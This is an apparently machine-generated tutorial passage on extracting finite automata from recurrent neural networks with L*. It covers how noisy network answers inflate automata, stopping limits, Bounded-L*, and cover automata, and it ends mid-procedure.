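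The theorems show that a network whose state stays within a fixed range can separate more and more classes only by relying on smaller and smaller differences in that state. They don't prove that a trained network's language has a small DFA, because the network normally runs without added noise when L* queries it and gives the same answer to the same string every time.

Networks that implement a small DFA have more room between their states. According to Casey, such a network must organise its state space to mirror the states of the minimal DFA. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* describes this as a set of separate regions, one per DFA state, where each symbol takes every point of a region into a single region, possibly the same one. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation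 function during training and found that the hidden units moved towards their extreme values, forming clusters that resembled the states of a DFA.

### Kolen's objection to extraction

Kolen argues in *Fool's Gold* that an extracted automaton may reflect the method of observation more than the network. The argument is against methods that use regions of the hidden space as states, as the abstraction described earlier does.

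As an example, he follows a thousand starting points in a three-unit network, all within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lie on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by the fiftieth they have spread across the whole area the network's states occupy. However finely one divides such a space, points that start in the same region will eventually separate, so the region does not behave like a single state.

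Kolen's other example is a point that moves in a circle at constant speed while an observer notes its position at regular intervals. If the observer records only "left" or "right", the result is a series of runs of almost equal length. Across many different speeds, these series form a context-free language that, like aⁿbⁿ, is not regular. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same motion produces a language that is not even context-free.

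L* avoids part of this problem because it groups prefixes by the network's outputs when different suffixes are appended, instead of dividing the hidden space. This follows the definition of a state that Kolen says extraction should use. But that definition covers all possible suffixes, and L* can test only finitely many, so the number of states in a hypothesis depends partly on which suffixes L* has tried.

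The language a network implements also depends on the rule that turns its output into "accept" or "reject". With a threshold other than 0.1, the LSTM in the previous section could have implemented a different language.

### Three kinds of language

When L* runs on a trained network, it helps to distinguish three kinds of language that the network might implement.

L* can build the full DFA of a small regular language, such as the set of strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The run finishes if the search for counterexamples is good enough.

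A structured language follows a simple rule but has infinitely many Nerode classes, or too many for L* to build a state for each. Examples include aⁿbⁿ, with n either unbounded or capped in the millions, and some regular languages that finite-precision networks can handle well. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) studies fixed-precision networks on brackets of several types with limited nesting depth. A DFA for such a language needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets. With five bracket types and a maximum depth of ten, that makes 12,207,031 states, plus a rejecting sink.

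An irregular language has no short description. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the 2,047 binary strings of length at most ten, and accept the string if the coin lands heads. There are 2²⁰⁴⁷ possible results. Fewer than 2¹⁴²⁹ DFAs have at most 100 states, so together they can reproduce fewer than one in 2⁶⁰⁰ of these results.

A network's answers cannot be random in this sense on all strings, because its weights are a finite description of its language. With a two-symbol alphabet, the GRU network with two layers of 50 units has about 23,000 weights, or roughly 740,000 bits. There are over a million strings of up to 19 symbols, so the weights cannot encode an independent answer for each one. For a network, "irregular" therefore means that no description much shorter than the weights reproduces its answers.

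| Kind of language | Example | States in the smallest DFA | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regular | Number of 1s is a multiple of three | 3 | The DFA itself |
| Structured | aⁿbⁿ, with a counter that stops at 16,777,216 | 33,554,434 | A counter |
| Structured | Five types of bracket, nested up to ten deep | 12,207,032 | A stack with a depth limit |
| Irregular | A coin toss for each string of up to ten symbols | Almost always more than 100 | None |

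A single network can combine these kinds. It may follow a simple rule on strings that resemble its training data and answer irregularly on others. L*'s hypotheses then grow for both reasons.

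## How erratic answers on unfamiliar strings inflate the automaton

L* cannot disregard a wrong answer, so if a network follows a simple rule on most strings but occasionally breaks it, L* needs extra states to reproduce the exceptions it encounters. Random exceptions on 1 per cent of short strings are enough to turn a two-state automaton into one with more than ten thousand states.

### A single exception

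L* compares the rows of its table cell by cell, so two rows that agree in 999 columns and differ in one stand for different states. Angluin designed L* for a teacher who makes no errors, so it doesn't discount a single disagreement as a statistical method might. Every hypothesis has to reproduce every answer in the table.

A DFA for the language of strings with an even number of 1s needs two states. Suppose a network classifies every string correctly except the string of ten 0s, which it wrongly rejects. The network's language is still regular, but its minimal DFA has 13 states. Eleven of them are for the prefixes of the exceptional string, including the empty string and the full string. Each prefix needs its own state because each is a different number of 0s short of the exception. The other two states track parity after a 1 or an eleventh 0 rules out the exception. Misclassifying any other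 single string of length 10 would also require 13 states, and a single exception of length 100 would require 103.

L* starts with the correct two-state machine for parity, and the only counterexample is the string of ten 0s. A sampler that draws strings of length 10 uniformly has a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing it each time. If the teacher returns this string, L* adds its prefixes to S, adds columns of up to nine 0s, and proposes a hypothesis with 12 states.

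This hypothesis is worse than the first. It uses the start state both for ε and for strings such as 11, so it extends one exception to infinitely many strings. It wrongly rejects every string that has a positive even number of 1s and ends in exactly ten 0s. A second counterexample, such as 11 followed by ten 0s, corrects this error and brings the hypothesis to 13 states.

### Thousands of exceptions

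There are 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 binary strings of up to 20 symbols. If a network breaks the parity rule on 1 per cent of them, there are about 21,000 exceptions. If these fall at random, there are about 2¹⁶⁹⁴⁰⁰ equally likely sets of exceptions, and each gives a different set of answers.

A single DFA gives only one set of answers, so the question is how many DFAs there are of a given size. With n states and two symbols, a DFA has 2n transitions, each leading to one of n states, and every state either accepts or rejects. That makes n²ⁿ · 2ⁿ combinations. Many of them are the same machine with its states numbered differently, and since there are (n − 1)! ways to number the states other than the start state, the number of different languages is at most about

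n²ⁿ · 2ⁿ / (n − 1)!

For n = 10,000 this is about 2¹⁵⁷³⁰⁹. DFAs with up to 10,000 states can therefore reproduce fewer than one in 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ of the possible patterns of exceptions. The number of DFAs equals the number of patterns at about 10,700 states, so almost every pattern needs a DFA of at least roughly that size, while the rule alone needs two states.

The calculation depends on the exceptions being random. A network that breaks the parity rule on every string beginning with seven 0s makes 16,383 exceptions up to length 20, nearly as many as before, yet a DFA with nine states can reproduce its answers. Seven states count the opening 0s, from none to six, and the other two track parity. On the seventh opening 0, the DFA moves to the wrong parity state, so its answers from then on are the opposite of what parity requires, as the network's are.

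A trained network probably falls somewhere between these cases. The two-layer GRU from the previous section has about 740,000 bits of weights, more than the 169,400 bits needed to specify a random pattern of this kind, so its size does not rule out such a pattern. But nothing in training favors errors that are independent from one string to the next.

### Why filling the table leads away from the training data

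L* can't limit its queries to strings like those in the training data, though it would meet fewer exceptions if it could. Its table covers every combination of a stored prefix and a stored suffix, so once a suffix has separated one pair of prefixes, L* has to try it on all the others too, as *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) sets out.

In the worked run on aⁿbⁿ, for example, the table joins the prefix aabb and the suffix abb, both taken from strings in the language, into aabbabb, which is not in the language. Weiss and colleagues trained the LSTM only on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, so its answer to aabbabb depends on how it happens to extrapolate. L* gives that answer the same weight as the LSTM's answer to aabb.

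The effect grows with the alphabet. A hypothesis with 134 states over 38 symbols requires a table with at least 5,093 rows, because each state has 38 one-symbol extensions. The table also needs at least eight columns, since seven columns of 0s and 1s allow only 128 different rows. It therefore has at least 40,744 cells, though some hold the same string.

### The email network

Weiss and colleagues ran an extraction on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The addresses end in .com, in .net, or in .co. followed by two letters, and the alphabet is the lower-case letters, the digits, @ and the full stop. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly.

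The search for counterexamples took 1.6 seconds to find 25.net, which the network wrongly accepts although it has no @ sign. The network also wrongly accepts 5x.nem and 2hs.net. A random sampler found none of these in 400 seconds, which is unsurprising given that there are about three billion six-character strings over this alphabet.

The search returned seven counterexamples in all. The network correctly rejected the other four, including 9s.not and @cp.net, but the hypothesis accepted them, probably because L* had generalised too far from the network's mistakes, as it did from the string of ten 0s.

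After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states. The teacher refuted it 4.43 seconds later, and L* spent the rest of the 400 seconds on a refinement it did not finish. The 134-state DFA's accuracy on the training set was nearly random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small DFA to represent.

### The network trained on three kinds of brackets

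In another experiment, the hypotheses were good before they deteriorated. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with two layers of 50 units as a language model on 50,000 strings of correctly nested round, square and curly brackets, mixed with the letters a, b and c. They turned its probabilities into decisions as they had for aⁿbⁿ, but with a threshold of 0.01, and used the abstraction to search for counterexamples.

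For the first 128 seconds, almost every counterexample introduced one new way to nest brackets, such as ({}) or {[]}. The 24th hypothesis had 26 states and accepted many correct nestings up to depth three. The next counterexample, [([])], increased the number of states to 47. A DFA that handled every correct nesting up to depth three would need only 41, including a rejecting sink.

The counterexample is correctly nested, and the GRU correctly accepts it. The mistakes came from the membership queries that followed, as L* filled and repaired its table. One of the shortest strings that lead to a new accepting state is [([a]]), which the GRU also accepts even though its brackets close in the wrong order. The 47-state DFA first goes wrong on this string at the letter a, which leads to a different state when a letter should leave the state unchanged.

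The extra states also slowed the run. Each earlier refinement had taken less than 10 seconds, but this one took 68, and later ones took 15 to 35. Weiss and colleagues suggest that similar mistakes may explain why L* got stuck after the 57-symbol counterexample sampled from the same GRU.

### Accuracy of the network and size of the automaton

A larger set of extractions shows how automata grow as networks become less accurate. Weiss and colleagues generated random DFAs with ten states over three symbols, trained networks on them, and gave each extraction 30 seconds. Each row below is an average over ten networks.

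| Network | Units per layer | Accuracy of network on test set | States in extracted DFA | Counterexamples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 5.2 |
| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 4.6 |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| GRU | 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 5.6 |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 3.8 |

The number of counterexamples hardly changes, while the number of states rises more than sevenfold. Most of the excess states therefore come from what L* finds while repairing the table after each counterexample. The problem can be present even when test accuracy is high. The GRUs with 100 units have an accuracy that rounds to 100 per cent, but their automata have more than twice as many states as the target.

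The automaton grows even faster when the network is less accurate. For random ten-state DFAs over ten symbols, the smaller networks reached only 74 to 79 per cent test accuracy. After 1,000 seconds, their hypotheses averaged between 728 and 830 states, each built from fewer than ten counterexamples. For aⁿbⁿ, by contrast, each counterexample eventually adds two states.

These experiments cannot show whether the networks' errors were random or followed some rule. The experimenter has to control the errors to find out.

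### Experiments with known errors

In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022) used known DFAs in place of networks, corrupted their answers, and tested whether extraction recovers the original DFA. The DFAs were random, with about 10 to 50 states. For extraction, they used Kearns and Vazirani's later version of L\*, which adds one state per round. They tested equivalence on random strings with an average length of 99 and stopped each run after at most 250 rounds.

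Their simplest kind of noise flips the answer to each string with a fixed probability, and a string always gets the same answer. The table gives averages over fifty DFAs, and each percentage is how often two devices disagree on random strings.

| Answers flipped | Extracted DFA against original DFA | Extracted DFA against noisy device |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% |
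| 0.15% | 0.027% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.10% |

At low noise, extraction removes most of the errors. With 0.1 per cent of answers flipped, the extracted DFA is about sixteen times closer to the original than the noisy device is. The benefit disappears at around 0.25 per cent, and beyond that extraction adds errors. With 1 per cent flipped, the extracted DFA describes both the original and the noisy device poorly. It agrees with the device on only about 87 per cent of strings, whereas the original would agree on 99 per cent.

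In an extended version with the same title, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) report that for sixty DFAs with 20 to 60 states, the extracted DFAs averaged 67 states at 0.1 per cent noise, 95 at 0.25 per cent and 183 at 1 per cent, even after minimisation. The cap on rounds limited these sizes, because the equivalence test rarely accepted a hypothesis. By the thirtieth round, the test's formula requires more than 5,000 strings, and at 0.1 per cent noise even a perfect copy of the original DFA would agree on all of them only about once in 200 attempts.

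A second kind of noise gives each symbol of the string a small probability of being replaced by another before the DFA classifies it. The results were similar. When the noisy device differed from the original DFA on about 0.08 per cent of strings, the extracted DFA differed from the original on only 0.002 per cent. Above a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, the extracted DFA was again less accurate than the noisy device.

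Errors that follow a rule gave a different result. Khmelnitsky and colleagues added a counter that goes up or down by a fixed amount for each symbol, and made the device accept every string whose final count is zero or less, whatever the DFA's answer. Across 160 DFAs, the extracted automaton was on average no closer to the original than the noisy device was, however rare the errors were. When the noisy device differed from the original on about 0.25 per cent of strings, the extracted DFA differed from the original on 0.40 per cent and from the noisy device on 0.26 per cent, because L* was fitting the automaton to the counter, as it does on aⁿbⁿ.

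Ye and colleagues also tested a case resembling a network with one unfamiliar region. The original DFA rejects every string that begins with aaa, while the device accepts each such string with probability one half and agrees with the DFA on all others. Over about 300 runs, the extracted DFA was on average closer to the original than to a version that accepts all these strings, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3, so L* only partly removed the erratic region.

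### How random a network's errors can be

Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute the contrast to the lack of structure in random noise. They prove that independent flips almost surely produce a language that is not recursively enumerable, meaning no program can list its members. If each answer is flipped with probability p, the noisy device agrees with any fixed language on the first n strings with probability at most max(p, 1 − p)ⁿ. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so the device matches that language with probability zero. Because there are only countably many programs, the probability that the device matches the language of any of them is also zero.

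Replacing the symbols of a string does not always destroy structure in this way. For example, if the DFA accepts exactly the strings of odd length, replacing symbols does not change whether it accepts a string, because the length stays the same.

The theorem cannot apply to a trained network, because a program containing the network's weights can compute all its answers. The network's errors may look random over the strings that a run reaches, but they may also follow a rule, as the counter does. The threshold of 0.25 per cent comes from independent flips, one range of automaton sizes and one distribution of strings, so it is not a safe error rate for networks. Ye and colleagues leave recurrent networks to later work.

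### When the same string gets different answers

In all these experiments, the same string always gets the same answer, right or wrong, as it does in a trained network run in the ordinary way. A network's answers may vary if its operators leave on dropout, a training technique that disables random units at each step. They may also vary when the output is very close to the threshold, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time.

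Answers that change when the same string is queried again cause problems for L* that fixed errors do not. A string of m symbols can fill up to m + 1 cells of the table, one for each way of splitting it into a prefix and a suffix. If L* queries the network again for each cell, those cells can contradict one another, and then no DFA can reproduce the whole table. A counterexample can also fail to change the hypothesis, because the network may reject the string during the equivalence query and accept it when L* fills in the table.

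Storing the first answer to each string and reusing it, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues do when they generate random errors, removes the contradictions. But the errors become permanent, and L* still builds states for them. Asking about each string several times and taking the majority answer removes more of the errors. If each answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong for about one string in 100,000. Repetition doesn't correct fixed errors, such as the network's acceptance of 25.net, because the answer is the same every time. Ye and colleagues list answers that vary between repeated queries as a form of noise still to be studied.

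### Faithful report or noise

There are two ways to read a large automaton that L* has extracted from an imperfect network. The first is that the network itself is complex and L* is right to report it. Weiss and colleagues support this reading by arguing that, because every counterexample in their method is genuine, "every separate state in the final extracted automaton" is justified by strings on which the network behaves differently. For someone checking whether a network is safe to rely on, the states that record its acceptance of 25.net are the most useful part of the result.

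On the second reading, the errors are noise, and a useful description should leave them out. Weiss and colleagues concede that a large automaton is "not necessarily incorrect", but they regard the growth as a limitation and call for ways to recognise and overcome noise in a network's behaviour. Someone who wants to know what rule the bracket network learned gets more from the 26-state hypothesis than from the 47-state one.

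The first reading is strongest when the run finishes. The property guarantees that the states are needed to reproduce the answers L* has seen, but not that the automaton predicts any others. The 134-state DFA for the email network has this property, yet it does little better than guessing on the training set. The second reading requires a definition of noise. Khmelnitsky and colleagues could measure noise because they had the original DFA, but a network trained on real data may have no such original. An error that follows a rule, like their counter, may be what a user needs to know about.

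One way to act on the second reading is to let the teacher leave some queries unanswered. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) studies incomplete teachers, whose answers may be missing rather than wrong. The goal is to find the smallest DFA that accepts every string in one set and rejects every string in another, and may do either with the rest. If the teacher gave no answer for the string of ten 0s, two states would again be enough for the parity language. But deciding which of the network's answers to withhold requires tests that separate noise from structure.

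## Setting limits on time, states and string length

When L* cannot finish, the automaton it returns depends on the limit that stops it. Two people who query the same network, one with a time limit and the other with a limit on states, will usually get different automata. Other people can reproduce a stopping point set by the number of states or queries, because these are counted in the run itself, but they cannot reliably reproduce one set by a time limit.

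### What the table costs

L* spends most of a long run filling its observation table. If S holds one prefix for each of n states and the alphabet has k symbols, there are n rows for the states and kn rows for their one-symbol extensions. The number of membership queries is then about

n × (k + 1) × number of suffixes

In the original L* algorithm, each column added to repair an inconsistency produces at least one new distinct row. The first column already separates accepted from rejected prefixes, so n states need at most n − 1 suffixes. For the 134-state hypothesis from the email network, whose alphabet has 38 letters, the formula gives 134 × 39 × 133 = 695,058 queries.

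This figure is rough. Using the minimum of eight suffixes would reduce the total to about 42,000, but S often holds several prefixes for the same state, which raises the total. In the worked run on aⁿbⁿ with n capped at 20, the formula gives 5,166 cells, but the table had 19,311.

With n − 1 suffixes, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of states. An automaton with 268 states over the same alphabet would take about 2.8 million queries, so going from 134 to 268 states takes three times as many queries as reaching 134. The strings also get longer, and the network runs one more step for each added symbol. A time limit therefore tends to expire during a long round, as it did in the email run, and L* produces no new hypothesis until that round ends.

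### Time limits

Only a time limit fixes in advance how long a run will take. Its main drawback is that the result depends on the machine and the program. In *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms for Neural Sequence Acceptors*, Garat, da Silva and Iturbide (2024) sped up L* by storing rows in a hash table instead of comparing them one by one. With the same time limit, their version could return a larger automaton from the same network. Weiss and colleagues name the type of cloud machine they used and mostly measure processor time, which excludes time the program spends waiting. Both choices make it easier to approximate their stopping points, but not to reproduce them exactly.

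They also tested how much a longer time limit improves the result, using the 40 imperfectly trained networks from the previous section, whose test accuracy averaged 74 to 79 per cent. (In the text it is below "0.8%", which appears to be a slip for 80 per cent.) Each of ten random DFAs had four networks: an LSTM and a GRU with 50 units per layer, and one of each with 100. Weiss and colleagues ran one extraction from each network at each of five time limits, 200 in all. The table shows the average number of states in the last hypothesis and its agreement with the network on random strings of length 1,000.

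| Limit | LSTM, 50 units | LSTM, 100 units | GRU, 50 units | GRU, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 116 states, 0.85 | 113 states, 0.77 | 132 states, 0.86 | 141 states, 0.76 |
| 100 s | 178 states, 0.86 | 200 states, 0.79 | 210 states, 0.86 | 174 states, 0.78 |
| 200 s | 300 states, 0.86 | 313 states, 0.80 | 352 states, 0.87 | 306 states, 0.78 |
| 500 s | 466 states, 0.88 | 532 states, 0.81 | 540 states, 0.89 | 567 states, 0.81 |
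| 1,000 s | 810 states, 0.90 | 728 states, 0.82 | 830 states, 0.89 | 780 states, 0.81 |

For the LSTMs with 50 units, twenty times as much extraction time produced seven times as many states, but agreement rose only from 0.85 to 0.90. The extra time also produced few new hypotheses, as the average number of counterexamples rose only from 5.9 to 9.1. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds on a single refinement of the table. The time grew faster than the number of states but more slowly than its square, which suggests that these tables had far fewer suffixes than the maximum.

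Weiss and colleagues also considered returning the abstraction, the DFA built from regions of the hidden space, instead of the last hypothesis. After 1,000 seconds, the abstraction agreed with the networks on only 62 to 70 per cent of the strings of length 1,000, compared with 81 to 90 per cent for the hypotheses.

More time did not help because the abstraction hardly changed. It averaged about 1,030 regions after 50 seconds and 1,033 after 1,000 seconds, nearly all of them from the initial division into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. One possible reason is that the teacher looks for a counterexample first and splits a region only if it finds none. Weiss and colleagues also point out that L* tests its prefixes with many suffixes, while the abstraction uses only a state's classification and its next transitions.

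When the time limit interrupts a round, Garat and colleagues build a "partial" automaton from the unfinished table. If an extension's row matches no state, its transition leads to a rejecting sink, and the program ignores any inconsistency in the table. They also save the table so that a later run can continue from it.

They tested both ideas on a known DFA with 50,000 states, in five consecutive runs of 300 seconds. The partial automaton reached an accuracy above 0.82 in the first run, which the last complete hypothesis matched only in the second. After 900 seconds the partial automaton had about 35,000 states and an accuracy of 0.88, a level that the complete hypotheses never reached. After 600 seconds, however, it was slightly less accurate than the complete hypothesis despite having more states. Because the target was a DFA without errors, the test does not show how well a partial automaton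 describes a network whose outputs are erratic.

### Limits on states and queries

A limit on states prevents an automaton from becoming too large to read or to check by machine. It also limits the number of rounds, because each counterexample adds at least one state. It does not limit the work within a round, so a single round can far exceed it. L* went from 26 states to 47 in one round on the network trained on three kinds of brackets, so a run with a limit of 30 would return an automaton with either 26 states or 47. A program can avoid finishing an oversized round by counting the distinct rows while it repairs the table and stopping as soon as the count exceeds the limit.

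A limit on membership queries controls the work within a round and, unlike a time limit, does not depend on the speed of the machine. However, it can stop L* while the table is still being made closed and consistent, and the last hypothesis may then come from a much earlier version of the table.

Two programs may also count queries differently. In the worked run on multiples of three, L* filled 18 cells with 14 queries because some cells corresponded to the same string. A query limit is therefore reproducible only if its definition states whether repeated strings and counterexample searches count towards it.

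A limit on equivalence queries prevents an endless series of counterexamples, but the size of the resulting automaton can still vary widely. After about ten counterexamples, a hypothesis may have 20 states, as in the worked run on aⁿbⁿ, or more than 800, as in the time-limit experiment. With Kearns and Vazirani's version of L*, it would have about eleven, whatever the language. The limit also doesn't guarantee that a run ends soon, since a single round can outlast any reasonable time limit.

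None of these counts guarantees the same stopping point if the counterexamples vary between runs. Another person can repeat a run exactly if the search for counterexamples is deterministic. If the search uses random sampling, they also need the random seed, the initial value that determines which strings the sampler draws.

### Bounded-L*

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted automata from networks with a version of L* that uses random sampling for equivalence queries. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box Explainability*, describes their algorithm, Bounded-L*, in detail. It has one limit on the number of states and another on the length of the strings in membership queries. The user also chooses an error rate α and a failure probability δ for the equivalence test. The algorithm works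 as follows:

1. L* sets up its table as usual and repairs it until it is closed and consistent. If a membership query exceeds the length limit, the algorithm sets a flag.
2. Once the table is closed and consistent, the algorithm checks the flag. If it is set, the run ends and returns the last hypothesis from an earlier round.
3. Otherwise, L* builds a new hypothesis and compares it with the network on a random sample. Only then does the algorithm compare the number of states with the limit.
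4. If the sample contains no disagreement, the algorithm returns the hypothesis, even if it is over the state limit.
5. If the sample contains a disagreement and the hypothesis is over the state limit, the algorithm returns the hypothesis anyway. If it is within the limit, L* adds the counterexample to the table and starts again from step 1.

The sample size follows the formula given earlier for random equivalence queries. For α = δ = 0.05, it is 74 strings in the first round and 199 in the tenth. If a hypothesis passes, the guarantee given with that formula holds.

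If a limit ends the run, the returned hypothesis has failed its test, and this guarantee no longer applies. Mayr derives a weaker one from the number of disagreements. Suppose the hypothesis disagreed with the network on k of r strings. The remaining r − k strings were all free of disagreement, and there are C(r, k) ways to choose which strings those are. If the true error rate is above α, the chance of seeing at most k disagreements is therefore less than C(r, k) · e^(−α(r − k)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for α gives

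α* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k)

With confidence 1 − δ, the hypothesis's error rate on the distribution is at most α*. For example, with three disagreements among the 199 strings of the tenth round, α* is 8.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With one disagreement it is 4.2 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent the user asked for, even though the hypothesis failed the test. If the user instead keeps α at 5 per cent and solves for the failure probability, three disagreements give a value of about 72, which is not a useful bound because a probability cannot exceed 1.

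The formula also gives a looser bound than necessary. For three disagreements among 199 strings, an exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives an upper bound of 3.9 per cent on the error rate, less than half of α*. Both bounds apply to a single test and to the distribution the strings were drawn from, while the guarantee for an accepted hypothesis covers all rounds together.

Mayr tried Bounded-L* on LSTMs trained on data from known automata. He used α = δ = 0.05 except in the first experiment, where he varied both.

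| Training language | Network's test error | Limits | Extracted automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and all strings ending in a | 0 | None reached | The original DFA in all 100 runs |
| A DFA from earlier research | 43% | 10 states | 6 different DFAs in 20 runs, with 11 to 13 states |
| The same DFA, with other training data | 33% | Query length 12 | 11 different DFAs in 20 runs, with 4 to 27 states |
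| Alternating bit protocol, a communication protocol | 25% | Query length 5 | 2 different DFAs, with 2 and 4 states |
| Valid sequences of actions in an online shop | 0.006% | Query length 16 and 10 states | 6 different DFAs, with 3 to 13 states |

In both experiments on the DFA from earlier research, all 20 runs reached the limit. With the limit on states, every extracted automaton disagreed with its network on less than 5 per cent of test strings, so each run met the user's target without passing the test. With the limit on query length, every automaton disagreed on more than 5 per cent. The two experiments used different networks as well as different limits, so the results do not prove that limiting states is better.

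The extraction from the online shop's network was useful despite the limits. The LSTM had made only one error in 16,000 test sequences, but it accepted a sequence in which the customer made a purchase after emptying the shopping cart. Most of the extracted automata rejected that sequence, which drew attention to the network's mistake.

Mayr regards the variation between runs as a key problem. It comes partly from the random samples and the choice of counterexample. Bounded-L* returns the shortest counterexample in its sample, and a preliminary study of other selection rules found none that worked better.

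### Long queries and long counterexamples

A limit on query length keeps L* from querying strings far longer than those in the training data, but it stops the run earlier than one might expect. The longest string in a table consists of the longest prefix, one more symbol and the longest suffix. In the worked run on aⁿbⁿ, a hypothesis with a cap of n requires queries of up to 3n + 2 symbols. With a query limit of 40 symbols, the last hypothesis would have a cap of 12 and make its first error at length 26.

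Many long queries come from long counterexamples, so limiting counterexample length can help. When Weiss and colleagues extracted from the GRU trained on three kinds of brackets, they searched for counterexamples by generating strings of up to 100 symbols from the GRU's own next-symbol probabilities, instead of using the abstraction. This produced correctly nested brackets, and the teacher rejected the first hypothesis in under a second. But the counterexample was the 57-symbol string mentioned earlier, with brackets nested up to four deep, and L* never reached a second equivalence query in the 400 seconds.

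When L* adds this counterexample and its prefixes to S, S has at least 58 members, counting the empty string. The alphabet has nine symbols, so the table has at least 523 rows, and L* needs an answer for every row each time it adds a column. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the GRU's errors may have slowed L* further, if the long string led to many of them at once.

In a repeat of the run with a maximum sample length of ten, L* produced 23 hypotheses in 400 seconds, and every equivalence query took less than six seconds. But the automata were less regular than those from the abstraction. The last of the 23 accepted ]]]}, which the GRU correctly rejects.

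The length limit cannot explain this error, because the string has only four symbols. More likely, the sampler seldom generates strings to which the GRU gives low probability, so it misses many that the hypothesis wrongly accepts. The limit does rule out other counterexamples, such as any string with brackets nested six deep, which needs at least twelve symbols. If a run ends because no short counterexample remains, the extracted automaton may still be wrong on longer strings.

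The binary search described in the first section is another way to handle long counterexamples. It finds a separating suffix in a string of 57 symbols with about six queries, and L* does not have to add every prefix to S. The suffix may still be long.

### Correctness up to a fixed length

The limits above stop an extraction that might otherwise never finish. A limit on string length instead makes the task finite, because the DFA only has to be correct on strings of up to ℓ symbols. There are finitely many such strings, so a suitable DFA always exists, even if the network's language is not regular.

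Such a DFA is known as a cover automaton. *Minimal Cover-Automata for Finite Languages* (Santean, Campeanu and Yu, 2001) defines it for a finite language as a DFA that accepts every string in the language and possibly others, provided they are longer than any string in the language. Checking a string's length as well is then enough to decide whether it belongs to the language (Champarnaud, Guingne and Hansel, 2005).

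An automaton can need far fewer states if it may give any answer on strings above the length limit. For example, a DFA that accepts exactly the strings of up to 20 symbols with an even number of 1s needs 41 states, because it has to track length as well as parity. A cover automaton for the same set tracks only parity and needs two.

Florentin Ipate published a version of L* for cover automata in 2012. *Model learning and test generation using cover automata*, by Ipate, Stefanescu and Dinca, builds on such a variant to construct an approximate model of a system and a set of tests for it.

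The main change from L* is in how the algorithm compares prefixes. It counts two prefixes as similar if no suffix separates them while keeping both extended strings within ℓ symbols. This relation is not transitive. For example, in aⁿbⁿ with ℓ = 2, aa is similar to both a and b, because only the empty suffix fits after aa and all three strings are rejected. But a and b are not similar, because the suffix b separates them. The algorithm therefore cannot simply group equal rows, and there may be several smallest cover automata. They all give the same answers up to length ℓ, so another person who uses the same ℓ can reproduce those answers but may get a different DFA.

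The number of states in a smallest cover automaton is the automaticity of the network's language at length ℓ. It grows in proportion to ℓ for aⁿbⁿ and exponentially for the language of words written twice. Erratic answers also make the cover automaton large, since the earlier estimate of 10,700 states for random exceptions to the parity rule still applies at ℓ = 20.

The guarantee also requires equivalence queries that are exact up to length ℓ. The simplest method is to test every string up to that length. If the program stores the hidden state for each prefix, each string takes only one more step of the network. The bracket network has nine symbols, which gives 597,871 strings up to length six and 5,380,840 up to length seven. The longer search would include [([a]]), one of the wrongly nested strings that the GRU accepts. The email network has 38 symbols, which gives over two million strings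 up to length four, and the shortest valid address has seven symbols.

When exhaustive testing takes too long, random sampling can replace it, but the result has only a probabilistic guarantee. Mayr cautions that even this guarantee may be unachievable under any limits if the network's language is not regular. In principle, some DFA always satisfies it, because any distribution over finite strings gives little weight to very long ones. For example, if a sampler stops with probability 0.1 before each symbol, fewer than 5 per cent of its strings have more than 28 symbols, so any DFA that is correct up to length 28 has an error rate below 5 per cent. However, such a DFA may need too many states to be extracted in practice.

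### Faster learners

L* tests every prefix with every suffix to fill its observation table, which produces many answers it does not need. A discrimination tree, which Kearns and Vazirani introduced, avoids much of this work. Each leaf stands for a state, and each branching point holds a suffix. To find the state for a new prefix, the learner starts at the root. At each branching point, it queries the prefix followed by the suffix there and takes the "accept" or "reject" branch, until it reaches a leaf. With 134 states, a well-balanced tree needs about eight queries per prefix, while a table may need 133.

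TTT, which Isberner, Howar and Steffen published in 2014, also uses a discrimination tree, and it replaces long suffixes with shorter ones where it can.

Even an unbalanced tree reduces the number of queries. The hypothesis for aⁿbⁿ capped at 20 has 84 transitions, and the tree has at most 41 suffixes, so finding where all the transitions lead takes at most 84 × 41 = 3,444 queries, compared with 19,311 cells in the table.

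A faster learner does not change how many states a language requires, so its hypothesis for a non-regular language still grows without limit. If running time grows with the square of the number of states, a learner ten times as fast reaches about three times as many states in the same time. This roughly triples the length up to which the hypothesis is correct for aⁿbⁿ, but adds only about three symbols to that length for the language of words written twice.

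### How to choose the limits

The following procedure makes a countable limit the main one and keeps the clock in reserve:

1. Decide which string length matters for the intended use. If the program can test every string up to that length, learn a cover automaton and use the length as the main limit.
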